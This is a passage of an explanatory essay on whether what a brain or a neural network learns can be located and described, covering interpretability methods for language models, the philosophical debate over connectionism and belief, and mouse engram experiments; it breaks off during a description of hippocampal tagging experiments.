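# Whether what changes inside a brain or a neural network when it learns can be located and put into words

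## What learning changes, and what would count as locating or describing it

When a person learns something and still knows it the next day, something in their brain has changed. When a language model, a program that produces text by predicting one word after another, learns something in training, some of the numbers inside it change. Neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers have tried to work out whether such a change sits in a particular place, and whether anyone can say in words how it amounts to knowing the new thing. They often misunderstand one another because "located" and "described" each have several meanings, and an answer that is right under one meaning can be wrong under another.

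In an example from the philosophical literature on belief, somebody learns that the car keys are in the refrigerator. The learner may be a person who opened the door to get milk, or a language model whose training text included that sentence.

### Lasting storage and temporary activity

A brain contains billions of nerve cells, or neurons, which send each other electrical pulses across junctions called synapses. The stronger the synapse, the more a pulse affects the receiving cell. On the standard account, learning changes the strength of synapses and sometimes adds or removes them. Each pulse lasts about a millisecond, but a person who is asleep or thinking about something else still knows where their keys are, so the knowledge must rest on something that outlasts the activity.

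An artificial neural network copies this arrangement loosely. Each of its units, also called neurons, multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes on a new number, called an activation. The weights persist between uses, while the activations exist only while the network processes one input. A weight is only a rough parallel to a synapse, which is a living structure with many properties that can change, rather than one number. Researchers can also see more of an artificial network than of a brain. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares full access to a model's weights and activations to having a perfect map of someone's brain plus an electrode on every neuron, which no neuroscientist has. The same article points out that even all these numbers don't provide an explanation or let anyone predict how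 the model will respond to new prompts.

The difference between weights and activations matters for what counts as learning. If a user tells a chat model that the car keys are in the refrigerator and asks a minute later where they are, the model answers correctly without any change to its weights. The information is in activations that the model computes from the text of the conversation, so a new conversation starts without it unless training has put it into the weights.

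Training begins with random weights. The network predicts the next word in a piece of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right word slightly more likely. In the simplest version, each weight w changes by −η · ∂L/∂w, where L is the error, ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error grows as that weight grows, and η is a small number that sets the step size. A large model goes through this trillions of times. The weight update is the weights after a stretch of training minus the weights before it. For a model with eight billion weights, the update from a few sentences about car keys is a list of up to eight billion mostly tiny numbers.

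### Just enough about transformers

Most current language models share a design called the transformer. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers, and sends these vectors through a stack of layers. The model Llama 3.1 8B has 32 of them. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward block. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, attention mainly moves information from one position in the text to another, while feed-forward blocks work on each position separately and often do the retrieving of facts. Both parts add their output to the running vector and do not replace it:

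new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

For the prompt "The car keys are in the", attention can carry information about the keys forward to the last position, and feed-forward blocks can add something that makes "refrigerator" a more likely next word. Because these contributions are added together, experimenters can easily delete one part's contribution, or replace it with the contribution from a different prompt, and let the rest of the computation run.

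### Four ways to describe what changed

Someone who asks what changed when the model learned about the keys could want any of four answers:

- A content description states what the model learned: that the keys are in the refrigerator.
- A physical description lists which weights (or synapses) changed, and by how much.
- A training recipe gives the cause: these starting weights, this text, this learning procedure.
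- A linking description explains how the physical change carries the content.

Content and physical descriptions are often easy to produce. If an experimenter trains a model on one invented fact and the model then answers questions about it, the fact is the content description, and subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives the physical description. But nobody can list every synapse that changed in a living brain, and ordinary training doesn't come with a description of what the model learned. Barez and colleagues remark that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns, and they allow that a network may hold concepts for which people have no word.

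Someone can have both descriptions and still see no connection between a sentence about keys and eight billion numbers. The recipe does not explain the connection either, because rerunning it exactly produces the same numbers without showing why they make the model answer "refrigerator".

A made-up layer with four weights shows what a linking description looks like when there is one. The layer takes in two numbers and gives out two. The input (0.6, 0.8) stands for the car keys, and the output (1, −2) stands for the refrigerator. Learning adds 0.6 and 0.8 to the weights in the first row, and −1.2 and −1.6 to those in the second. When the keys pattern comes in, the first output now changes by 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, and the second by −1.2 × 0.6 − 1.6 × 0.8 = −2. Together these changes make the refrigerator pattern. The output for an input at right angles to the keys, such as (0.8, −0.6),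 doesn't change. Every weight moved, and no single weight stores the fact about the keys, but one sentence describes the whole change: the layer now adds the refrigerator pattern to its output when the keys pattern comes in, and responds as before to inputs at right angles to it.

That account is short because the example was designed to allow a short one. In a real model, the change is spread across dozens of layers with nonlinear steps between them, and nobody knows beforehand which patterns stand for what. The main dispute is whether ordinary learning has any such compact account.

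A plausible linking description is easy to write, so it helps to decide what a good one must achieve. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) grades claims about networks on six levels, from "some decoder can find this information" up to an account that predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to. A linking description should meet the highest level and let us predict, for instance, what the model would answer if someone reversed half of the weight changes.

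### Three meanings of "the knowledge is here"

Representational localization means that a piece of information can be read out from a small set of units. Researchers usually test for it with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations of those units and checked on new cases. For example, a researcher might train a probe to distinguish prompts in which the keys are in the refrigerator from prompts in which they are in a drawer.

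Causal localization means that interfering with a small set of units changes the behaviour that depends on the information. Researchers remove the units' contribution (ablation) to test whether the units are necessary. They also copy the units' activations from a run on one input into a run on another (activation patching) to test whether the units are enough to shift the answer.

Editable localization means that changing only a small region of the weights alters one piece of knowledge and leaves other knowledge alone. After the edit, the model's answers should place the car keys in the drawer however the question is worded, and should still place the house keys on their hook.

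It would be convenient if all three tests pointed to the same spot. They often do not.

A probe can recover information from a network's activations that the network does not use. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied a vision transformer, which takes in an image as a grid of patches, trained to count black shapes. The model gives its count from a separate summary token. In the final layers, a probe on a single patch containing a shape recovered the total count more than 90% of the time, yet replacing those activations with ones from an image with a different count did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly, but transplanting one shape's activations from a two-shape image into a one-shape image changed the answer from 1 to 2. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that by the final layers attention has stopped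 carrying information from the patches to the summary token, so the count remains in the patches but no longer affects the answer. The model is small and the images are very plain, but one clear counterexample is enough to show that a successful probe does not by itself establish use.

Language models show a milder version. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a truth-detecting probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and broke the probe's direction down into features. Only about 12% of the features the probe weighted most were also among those to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Removing these shared features flipped 13 to 27% of answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language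 Models* (2026) reports a similar split for relations between broader and narrower concepts. Probes could read these relations in all four models, but in one, Qwen3 14B, the directions they found only weakly controlled the output.

A probe can also mislead if its classifier is powerful enough to work out the answer from partial information, or even from noise, so Barez and colleagues recommend simple probes and a comparison with probes on random activations. Another check is to erase what the probe found and see whether the network's behaviour gets worse. If the probe's direction is w and the activation vector is h, the experimenter subtracts the part of h that lies along w, leaving h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w. Worse behaviour suggests that the network used the information, but unchanged behaviour does not prove that it didn't, because a copy elsewhere may sustain the behaviour.

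When one layer of a network is disabled, later layers can partly compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, tested this on a seven-billion-weight model completing factual sentences. They measured how strongly each layer's output pushed towards the right word, then disabled one attention layer at a time. In one example, disabling layer 18 made layer 20 push harder. When they disabled middle layers, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost push. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found such compensation across several model families, though it was incomplete and varied greatly between prompts.

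Not all of this compensation comes from a backup part becoming active. Suppose one layer adds 10 units of support for a word and a later block always subtracts 7 in response, for a net effect of 3. Removing the first layer also removes the subtraction, so the output falls by only 3, and it looks as if something made up for the other 7. McGrath and colleagues had already seen late feed-forward blocks behave this way and included them in the 70%. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) tested a standard task in which a model must pick the right name to finish a sentence. All seven of the apparent compensators that followed the paper's rule were already offsetting other components in the undamaged model. Some models do have real backups. GPT-2 small, an early language model, has 144 attention heads, the parallel units that make up its attention layers. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows that eight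 known backup heads look unimportant while the model is intact but rank near the top in importance once three primary heads are removed.

Either way, a part's contribution to an answer can be readable even if the knowledge can't be deleted there. Disabling layer 18's weights to erase a fact would probably remove only some of it. This is an inference, because McGrath and colleagues altered activations, not weights, and few studies directly compare what is readable with what is editable.

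Finding where a model normally processes a fact is a poor guide to where the fact can be overwritten. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to find the layers that mattered most for each of 652 facts the model GPT-J had learned. They then edited the facts at various layers. The average score for installing a new answer was above 96% at every layer they tried except the last, and the tracing results explained almost none of the variation in success. The score covers only the edited sentence, so edits at some layers may have damaged other knowledge more than edits at others.

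Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) found in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* that recalling one fact about a person or place usually takes several layers, often not adjacent ones. They suggest that an edit can work by interfering at any one of the necessary steps. For about 80% of facts, they also found a second route through other layers, though they could not tell whether the models ever use it without interference.

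### Superposition

All of these tests need a unit of analysis, and the obvious choice, the single neuron, often works poorly. Sharkey and colleagues note that single neurons respond to several kinds of feature in both artificial and biological networks. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as being about keys. Even so, some things in a network may have a specific location.

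Suppose one neuron responds to keys with strength k and another to milk with strength m. Shi and colleagues describe what happens if one rotates this arrangement by 45 degrees. The first neuron now carries (k − m)/√2 and the second (k + m)/√2. Both neurons respond to both things, so a researcher who looks at them one at a time can't separate keys from milk. But the rotation loses no information. Adding the two values and dividing by √2 gives exactly k, so "keys" is still a single direction in the space of activations, spread over both neurons but compact in other coordinates.

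Whether neurons are the natural coordinates depends on the part of the network. Barez and colleagues explain that a feed-forward block applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which gives some reason to think individual neurons are meaningful. No operation singles out individual coordinates in the running vector that passes between layers.

In superposition, a network goes further and stores more features than it has neurons, so each neuron takes part in many. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in small artificial networks. The simplest case stores two features in one number. Let each feature be 1 with a small probability p and otherwise 0, independently of the other, and let h = (first feature) − (second feature). Suppose we take a positive h to mean the first feature is present, a negative h to mean the second is, and zero to mean neither is. This rule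 is wrong only when both are present, which happens with probability p². It recovers 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variation, or about 99% when p is 1%. The best linear probe, which can only scale and shift h, recovers half, however rare the features are. So a linear probe's poor performance does not show that information is absent, because a nonlinear rule can sometimes recover it almost perfectly.

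Three features fit into two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When only one feature is present, discarding negative values recovers it exactly. When all three are present at equal strength, they cancel to zero, which is indistinguishable from having no features present. The scheme therefore works best for features that rarely occur together. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that large networks have far more room because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The drawback is interference. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that activating one feature slightly activates those that overlap with it.

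How far superposition describes large language models is less certain than the idea's popularity suggests. *Toy Models of Superposition* says it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large models as a hypothesis. Mixed neurons are not enough to establish it, because they also appear in networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own. Researchers now use tools such as sparse autoencoders to look for better coordinates, but finding neat features this way does not show that the network computes with them.

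### Located relative to what?

The example of the rotated neurons shows that whether something can be located depends on the units used. "Keys" has no neuron of its own there, but it does have its own direction. A direction that runs through every neuron may satisfy someone who wants a distinct, separable state, but it won't satisfy someone who wants a spot to cut out.

Whether a fact has a location depends just as much on how large the region is allowed to be. Every fact trivially has a location if the region can be the whole network, but if it can be only one layer, most of the facts that Hochman and colleagues traced have no location, because the average route in Llama 3.1 8B took about six steps, counting the input embedding. Most real disagreement is about sizes between these two, and people who say "localized" without giving a size may not actually disagree.

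A claim about what an edit changed also has to specify the test questions. An edit might change how a model completes "The car keys are in the" but not how it answers "What is in the refrigerator?" or "Where should I look before I drive to work?" Whether the edit reached the knowledge or only one way of expressing it depends on which of these questions belong to the test. A claim that someone could check would be more specific than "The model stores it in layer 6." It would be roughly that changing the weights of one particular feed-forward block is enough to alter the answers to twenty listed questions about the keys, while the answers to two hundred other listed questions stay the same.

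## Whether each thing known has its own part of the network

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) describe a man called Henry who wakes from a nap and has completely forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, but has forgotten nothing else. The story is easy to follow, and they use it to show that people ordinarily think of beliefs as separate items that a person can gain or lose one at a time. They then argue that some neural networks contain no such items. If human memory works like those networks, Henry had no separate belief about the keys to lose.

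### The argument

Ramsey and colleagues use the term propositional modularity for the ordinary view that beliefs are separate inner states with meanings, and that one belief can cause an action or a further belief while others play no part. They illustrate the last point with Inspector Clouseau. A butler says that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and he concludes that the butler is lying. He may have relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both, and people ordinarily assume that there is a fact about which it was.

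The picture allows beliefs to depend on each other to some extent. Nobody could believe that the keys are in the refrigerator without knowing what keys are. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, adds that some losses have to come together: if Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also forgets that he unplugged something. "One at a time" therefore has to mean something like "one small cluster at a time". (None of this concerns modularity in the more common sense, the division of a mind into specialized systems, which is the subject of *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026).)

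The second premise is about connectionist models, which represent the mind as an artificial neural network. It covers only models in which information is spread widely across the weights, and in which individual hidden units, the ones between input and output, stand for nothing in particular. The model must also describe thinking itself rather than the machinery that carries it out. Otherwise the argument would fail, because a network could be the hardware for a program that stores beliefs as separate sentences.

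Ramsey and colleagues argue that a network meeting these conditions has no separate, meaningful, individually active states. If such a network is the right model of human memory, then beliefs as people conceive of them do not exist. On this view, called eliminativism, beliefs are like phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things.

They argued only that if the brain is this kind of network, people don't have beliefs. They gave no argument that the brain is one, and in 1990 they thought it was too early to tell. They also expected some readers to reason in the other direction, that because people obviously have beliefs, the brain can't be this kind of network.

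### Networks A and B

Some older models of memory store each thing known in its own place. A semantic network, for example, stores each proposition as a node with labelled links to the concepts involved. Deleting the node for "Cats have paws" removes that proposition and leaves the rest of the memory unchanged. A researcher can also see which nodes a search activated and which it never reached.

For contrast, Ramsey and colleagues built a small network, Network A, with 16 input units, 4 hidden units and 1 output unit. It has 64 weights into the hidden units and 4 into the output unit. Each of these five units also has a bias, a number added to its total input, so training had 73 numbers to adjust. The first eight inputs encode an animal and the other eight a property. "Dogs have fur" is 11000011 00001111, and "Cats have fur" is 11001100 00001111. The training set had ten true propositions,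 such as "Fish have gills", and six false ones, such as "Cats have gills". Training stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one.

After training, Network A gives the right answer for all sixteen propositions, so in one sense it has stored them. But each answer depends on many weights, which also affect many other answers. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it "simply makes no sense" to ask whether the stored version of a particular proposition helped to produce a given answer.

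Network B had the same design and the same kind of training as the first network, but it was also trained on a seventeenth proposition, "Fish have eggs". The differences between the two networks were "many and widespread", and no identifiable part of those differences corresponded to the new proposition.

This comparison shows less than it seems to, because Network B was a separate network trained on all seventeen propositions, not Network A after learning one more. Two networks that start from different random weights usually end with different weights even if they learn exactly the same things. Swapping two hidden units, along with everything attached to them, moves 36 of the 73 numbers and changes none of the answers. Some of the difference between A and B, perhaps most of it, may therefore have nothing to do with the added proposition about fish eggs. Training a second network on the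 original sixteen propositions would have shown how much, but Ramsey and colleagues report no such control. A better match for Henry would be to take the finished Network A, teach it one more proposition and subtract the old weights from the new.

The extra fact could go in the eight weights that lead from input units 9 and 10. In the published codes, these units are off in all sixteen original propositions and on in "Fish have eggs". A unit that is off contributes nothing, so changing these weights can't affect the original answers. In the property half, "Fish have eggs" switches on units 9, 10 and 13, while "Fish have fins" switches on 13 and 14. If someone copies the four weights of unit 14 to unit 9 and sets the four weights of unit 10 to zero, each hidden unit receives the same total for both propositions, so the network answers "true" to both. Restoring the eight old weights removes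 the fact.

This is an easy success, because the code for eggs happens to use inputs that no other property uses. The network also learns slightly more than one proposition. It now treats eggs exactly as it treats fins, so it correctly rejects "Dogs have eggs" as well.

"Dogs have fur" is harder to isolate. Its code equals the code for "Dogs have paws" plus the code for "Cats have fur" minus the code for "Cats have paws". A hidden unit's total is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias, so the totals obey the same equation:

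total for "Dogs have fur" = total for "Dogs have paws" + total for "Cats have fur" − total for "Cats have paws"

The equation holds whatever the weights are, so any edit to the first 64 weights that changes what the hidden units receive for "Dogs have fur" also changes what they receive for at least one of the other three. Those other changes might be too small to flip any answers.

The overlap also helps the network judge new propositions. Ramsey and colleagues never trained Network A on "Cats have legs" or "Cats have scales", but it correctly accepted the first and rejected the second. It could do this only because what it had learned about other propositions affected its response to these two. A system that stored each proposition entirely separately would need some further mechanism to do the same.

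### Shared weights and separable facts

Does it follow from the sharing of weights that nobody can pull the stored facts apart? In at least one simple kind of network it does not. Consider again a layer with two inputs, two outputs and four weights, in which the input (0.6, 0.8) stands for the keys and the output (1, −2) for the refrigerator. Let the input (0.8, −0.6) stand for the umbrella and the output (3, 1) for the hall cupboard. If the layer starts from zero and learns both facts, its weights are the sums of two contributions:

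| | Keys | Umbrella | Finished weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights to first output | 0.6, 0.8 | 2.4, −1.8 | 3, −1 |
| Weights to second output | −1.2, −1.6 | 0.8, −0.6 | −0.4, −2.2 |

Every finished weight is a mixture of the two facts, but subtracting the keys' contribution makes the layer's response to the keys zero and leaves its response to the umbrella unchanged. We can also tell which stored fact produces a response. When the umbrella pattern comes in, the keys' contribution to the first output is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0, and their contribution to the second is also zero, so the response comes entirely from the umbrella fact.

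In a layer like this, a fact can be deleted exactly whenever its input pattern is not a combination of the others. The keys and the umbrella meet that condition, but "Dogs have fur" in Network A does not. The example proves very little about brains or language models, because a layer with two inputs can keep only two facts apart this way and real networks have nonlinear steps. But it shows that facts can share all their weights and still be removed separately.

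Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, offered another counterexample. They read Ramsey and colleagues as assuming that whenever the units and connections that store one item are active, everything else stored in them is active too. Egan describes their model as a very simple distributed network in which one representation can be added or deleted on its own. Defenders of the original argument replied that no feature of the model was both truly distributed and truly separate. That objection would be fair against the fish-egg edit, which uses eight weights that no other training proposition needs, but not against the example of the keys and the umbrella.

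### Toy networks, passing patterns and lasting dispositions

Critics also complained that Networks A and B were toys that would never scale up to thousands of propositions, and that they needed massive retraining to learn a single new fact, whereas Henry needs to hear about his keys only once. Ramsey and colleagues thought they had some reply to this but didn't need one, because if no network of this sort can model human memory, the "if" part of their thesis is false and the whole thesis is true by default. The logic is correct, but a thesis that is true for this reason tells us nothing about Henry. The complaint about scale is much weaker now that language models answer questions about huge numbers of facts, though those models may not meet the argument's other conditions.

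Another suggestion identifies a belief with a pattern of activity. When "Dogs have fur" goes into Network A, the four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and each proposition produces its own pattern. Ramsey and colleagues reply that most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, though they rarely think about it. Activation patterns don't last as long as such beliefs, and the network has only one at a time. This seems right, and it leaves the weights as the place to look for beliefs.

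The philosophers Ned Block and Frank Jackson suggested that the belief might be the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern, much as a sugar cube is soluble even when it is dry. Ramsey and colleagues accept that dispositions last but deny that they are separate. In Network A, they say, the disposition to respond one way to "Dogs have fur" is inseparable from the disposition to respond another way to "Fish have legs", so nobody can say that one was active and the other inactive. It is possible to say this about the keys and the umbrella, so the reply from Ramsey and colleagues holds only for some networks.

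The philosopher Andy Clark tried to explain which beliefs cause an action without treating each belief as a separate state. In *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich illustrates the proposal with a witness to a car crash who phones for help. The witness would not have phoned without believing there had been a crash, but would still have phoned without believing that cats have fur. We can therefore say that the first belief caused the call and the second did not, without finding either belief in the network.

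Stich objects that Clark's test gives the wrong result when a second belief could have led to the same conclusion. Suppose that Clouseau reasoned from his belief about the train and never thought of the hotel. Without the train belief, he might have remembered the hotel and reached the same conclusion, so the test would wrongly count the train belief as having played no part. People who experiment on language models have a similar problem when they remove a component and a backup takes over, which hides the first component's importance. They can remove both components, or record what was active during the original run. But these methods require a way to pick out the hotel belief and the train belief separately, and so would Clark's test if it were run as an experiment.

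### Whether ordinary talk of belief is about wiring

Egan accepts that many networks have no separate parts for separate propositions. Her main objection is that this doesn't show that the stored propositions have no separate effects. She argues that a gene can cause sickle-cell anaemia even if its chemical structure is an arbitrary jumble to a chemist. In the same way, a belief could be a separate cause in psychology without corresponding to any neat unit in the theory of networks.

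The sickle-cell gene is only partly comparable, because it has its own stretch of DNA, however untidy its chemistry. In a distributed network, the same weights store what the network knows about the keys, the umbrella and everything else. The gene shows that one cause can have a messy physical basis, but Egan's argument also requires many separate causes to share a single basis. The four-weight layer suggests that this can happen, but the equation for "Dogs have fur" suggests that it doesn't always.

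Egan also thinks that ordinary talk of belief makes no claim about inner architecture. By the age of six or seven, children use beliefs and desires to explain what people do, but there is no evidence that they have any view about how beliefs are built. On Egan's account, people do assume that beliefs are inner causes of behaviour. That assumption would be false if, for example, most humans turned out to be remote-controlled robots, but no ordinary finding about networks would refute it.

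This argument is persuasive about what people consciously think, but people can be committed to a claim they have never considered. The story about Henry makes sense to people who have no theory of memory, yet it may still require that something in him can be lost on its own. Corbi (1993), in *Classical and Connectionist Models*, disputes how much it requires, arguing that people already treat beliefs as partly dependent on one another.

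A similar dispute concerns concepts. Egan reports Martin Davies' argument that having a concept means having one inner state that is causally active whenever the concept is used. Paul Smolensky, whose account of connectionism Ramsey and colleagues relied on, had described a network that does not meet this standard, because its patterns for coffee in a cup, coffee in a jar and coffee with sugar have only a family resemblance. By Davies' standard, a person who worked like this would have no concept of coffee. Egan replies that the ordinary idea of understanding coffee does not require identical patterns.

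Clark agreed with Egan that people make no such demand, but he wanted to rule out, as believers, robots that follow an enormous table of instructions. According to Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, Clark therefore required believers to be conscious and able to notice when they have misapplied a concept. Stich doubted that his cat could notice such a mistake, but said that many in his family would insist that the cat has beliefs. He added that philosophers, himself included, had been guessing what ordinary people think, and that only empirical work could settle the question.

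Even if people are committed to separate beliefs and the brain has none, it may not follow that there are no beliefs. People may just have been wrong about them, as astronomers before Copernicus were badly wrong about the planets, which did exist. Ramsey and colleagues admitted that no general rule separates cases like the planets from cases like phlogiston, which turned out not to exist, and called the decision a judgment call. Stich later came to think that there may be no fact of the matter, because nothing settles what a word like "belief" refers to once the theory around it has turned out to be seriously wrong. If he is right, the dispute over the word can't be resolved, but people can still find out whether one fact can be removed without removing others.

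### Listing what an AI system believes

Attributing beliefs to a network is easier than finding a separate place for each one. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) wants researchers to describe AI systems by their propositional attitudes, states such as believing or wanting something to be the case. He argues that listing active concepts is not enough, because "kill" and "humans" are active both in a system that represents "Kill humans" and in one that represents "Don't kill humans". His long-term goal is thought logging, in which a second system would list what an AI system believes, wants and intends over time. A chess program's log might record 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win.

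Chalmers puts lasting beliefs in the weights and current judgments in the activations, much as the dispositional reply does. He holds that a system can have propositional attitudes without being built around them. He cites Ramsey and colleagues as a contrary view but doesn't answer their argument. His project largely doesn't need an answer, because a log could correctly record that a model believes the keys are in the refrigerator even if no part of the network were dedicated to that belief alone.

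He also raises a difficulty for every theory on which beliefs are stored separately. A system that believes that the keys are in the refrigerator arguably also believes that they are in the refrigerator or on the moon, and so on without end. No brain has a separate part for each of these beliefs, and neither does a semantic network. Egan makes a related point about theories on which the mind stores sentences. Their defenders assign symbols to a core of beliefs and treat the rest as dispositions, but haven't explained how the two are connected. So propositional modularity can hold for a core of beliefs at most, and a neural network shouldn't fail the test just because it has no separate part for "in the refrigerator or on the moon".

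Current tools are better at finding concepts than propositions. A sparse autoencoder, for example, describes a model's activations as a short list of active features. Chalmers notes that many of its units seem to correspond to concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge, but that there can't be a unit for every proposition. A more promising method, which he credits to Feng and colleagues (2024), uses separate probes to read names and countries from a model's activations, and a further probe to match each name with its country. It can then assemble the proposition "Greg lives in Italy" from reusable parts and the link between them, though the proposition has no unit of its own. But the method reads only activations, so it doesn't show how a fact is stored in the weights.

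A probe that finds something that tracks truth may not have found a belief. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, point out that people sometimes act on a claim without believing it, as a lawyer might assume during a trial that a client is innocent. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across settings, while such assumptions change with what is at stake. A probe trained on true and false sentences can't easily distinguish the two, so Friedman and Duede want researchers to test models' behaviour in many settings. They report no consensus on whether language models have beliefs.

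### Erasing one proposition

Ramsey and colleagues reported and answered an objection that suggests a test that avoids the word "belief". The test is whether one stored item can be erased without changing the others. A word processor may scatter the pieces of a sentence across a computer's memory, so that nobody could find the sentence by looking at the memory. Someone who knew the system well enough could still erase that sentence and leave the others untouched. According to the objection, neural networks may also store propositions separately, even if we can't see where each one is.

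Ramsey and colleagues conceded that they had no argument against this, and that their own argument would be "seriously undermined" if someone discovered such a code. They thought it was up to their critics to show that one was likely. In 1990 the critics could offer little support for this. Researchers have since edited facts in language models, but the results depend heavily on what they check afterwards.

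Any such check has to allow for beliefs that depend on the erased one. If someone erases the fact that the keys are in the refrigerator, the network should also stop answering that there is something metal in there, unless it has other evidence. It should still know that the milk is in the refrigerator, what a refrigerator is for, and where the house keys are.

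## Memory traces in animal and human brains

At the start of the twentieth century, the German scientist Richard Semon coined the word "engram" for the lasting trace of a memory in the brain, as Kwon recounts in *Learning Enhances Synapses Between "Memory Cells" in Mice*. The American psychologist Karl Lashley later spent about thirty years trying to find one. He taught rats to run mazes, removed pieces of their cerebral cortex and tested them again. How much the rats forgot depended mainly on how much cortex they had lost, and hardly at all on which part. In 1950, Lashley reported that he had not found an engram.

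That failure doesn't show that a maze memory has no location. A rat can find its way by sight, smell, touch and the feel of its own turns, so a rat that has lost one region may still have other ways to solve the maze. Cutting out a region also removes every cell in it, but the cells that carry one memory may be a small minority in several regions, mixed in with cells that carry other memories. To test for a trace like that, an experimenter has to select cells by what they did during learning rather than by where they are.

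### Tagging the cells that were active

Most engram experiments use contextual fear conditioning. The experimenter puts a mouse in an unfamiliar box and gives its feet a mild electric shock. When the mouse is put back in the box the next day, it freezes, and researchers measure its memory by the share of time it spends motionless.

Tagging relies on genes such as *Fos*. As West (2025) explains in *Genetic Mechanisms of Experience-Dependent Neuronal Plasticity*, a neuron starts copying these genes within minutes of a burst of activity. A typical experiment has four steps:

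1. The experimenter gives the mouse an extra gene that works only in cells where *Fos* is switched on, and only during a period that a drug controls.
2. The mouse learns during that period. Cells that are active at the time make the product of the extra gene, such as a light-sensitive channel, and their inactive neighbours don't.
3. A day or more later, the experimenter shines light into the region through an optical fibre. Some channels make the tagged cells fire, and others keep them quiet. (Other versions use a receptor that responds to a drug, or an enzyme that alters the tagged cells' synapses.)
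4. The experimenter compares how much the mouse freezes with the light on and off.

If silencing the tagged cells stops the mouse from freezing in the training box, their activity was necessary for that behaviour in that test. It doesn't follow that the cells store the memory, since cutting a telephone line also ends a conversation, even though the line stores none of it.

Suppose instead that firing the tagged cells makes the mouse freeze in a box it has no reason to fear. Their activity was then sufficient to cause freezing in an otherwise intact brain. But stimulating the cells that control its muscles could also make a mouse freeze, with no memory involved. These experiments therefore need control groups in which the experimenter tags cells while the mouse is in a harmless box, then fires them in the same way.

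### Strengthened synapses and learned fear

Cardozo, de Sousa and colleagues (2025), in *Synaptic potentiation of engram cells is necessary and sufficient*, looked for what changes in engram cells. They studied the basolateral amygdala, a region involved in learned fear, in mice whose recently active neurons glow green. Ninety minutes after training, they took brain slices and measured the strength of the synapses onto individual cells. Synapses had strengthened on the glowing cells but not on their dark neighbours. The groups were small, at six to nine each.

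Some mice spent a whole night in the box before the shock, which keeps them from linking the two. About as many of their amygdala cells glowed, but the synapses were no stronger, so the strengthening accompanied learning the link and not just cell activity. In mice that learned the link, the strengthening lasted at least seven days. It disappeared when they learned that the box was now safe, and it returned in the same cells after retraining.

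Cardozo and colleagues tested whether the memory depended on the tagged cells' synapses by giving those cells a mutant enzyme that weakens synapses as it builds up over several days. Six mice received the mutant enzyme and six received the normal one. Both groups froze four hours after training, before the mutant enzyme had built up. The mutant group's memory was impaired seven days after training and was still impaired at four weeks. When they instead put the mutant enzyme in cells that had been active in a different box, the mice still feared the training box.

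To test sufficiency, the experimenters tried to create a memory. Mice explored box B on one day and received a shock in box A on another, so they had no reason to connect box B with shocks. The experimenters tagged the cells active on each occasion in the amygdala and in regions that send signals to it. They then delivered light pulses at 100 per second, a rate that strengthens synapses. Afterwards the mice froze in box B but not in box C, where the experimenters had tagged no cells. Tagging only the cells active in box B, or only those active during the shock, produced no such memory. Slow pulses of one per second later removed the created memory. Each group had eight mice.

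Light-driven activity can spread to other regions, so Cardozo and colleagues also tried an enzyme that strengthens synapses only in amygdala cells that had responded to the shock. These mice became afraid too, but of every box, including box C. Strengthening those synapses was enough to produce fear, but not fear of box B in particular. The object of the fear depends on which inputs reach the amygdala cells, and therefore on cells elsewhere that respond to the box. The amygdala synapses carry only part of the memory's content, so the word "sufficient" in the paper's title needs qualifying.

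### Which moments leave a trace

*Fos* tagging marks every cell that was active over a period of minutes or hours, so it doesn't distinguish cells active when the animal explored the box from those active when it felt the shock or froze afterwards. In *Deconstruction of a memory engram reveals distinct ensembles recruited at learning*, Pouget, Morier and colleagues (2026) separated these groups in CA1, a part of the hippocampus. They used a tool that tags a cell only if light reaches it while its calcium level is high, as it is when the cell fires. By switching the light on and off, they could tag cells active during periods of a few seconds. They tested each group of cells in two ways.

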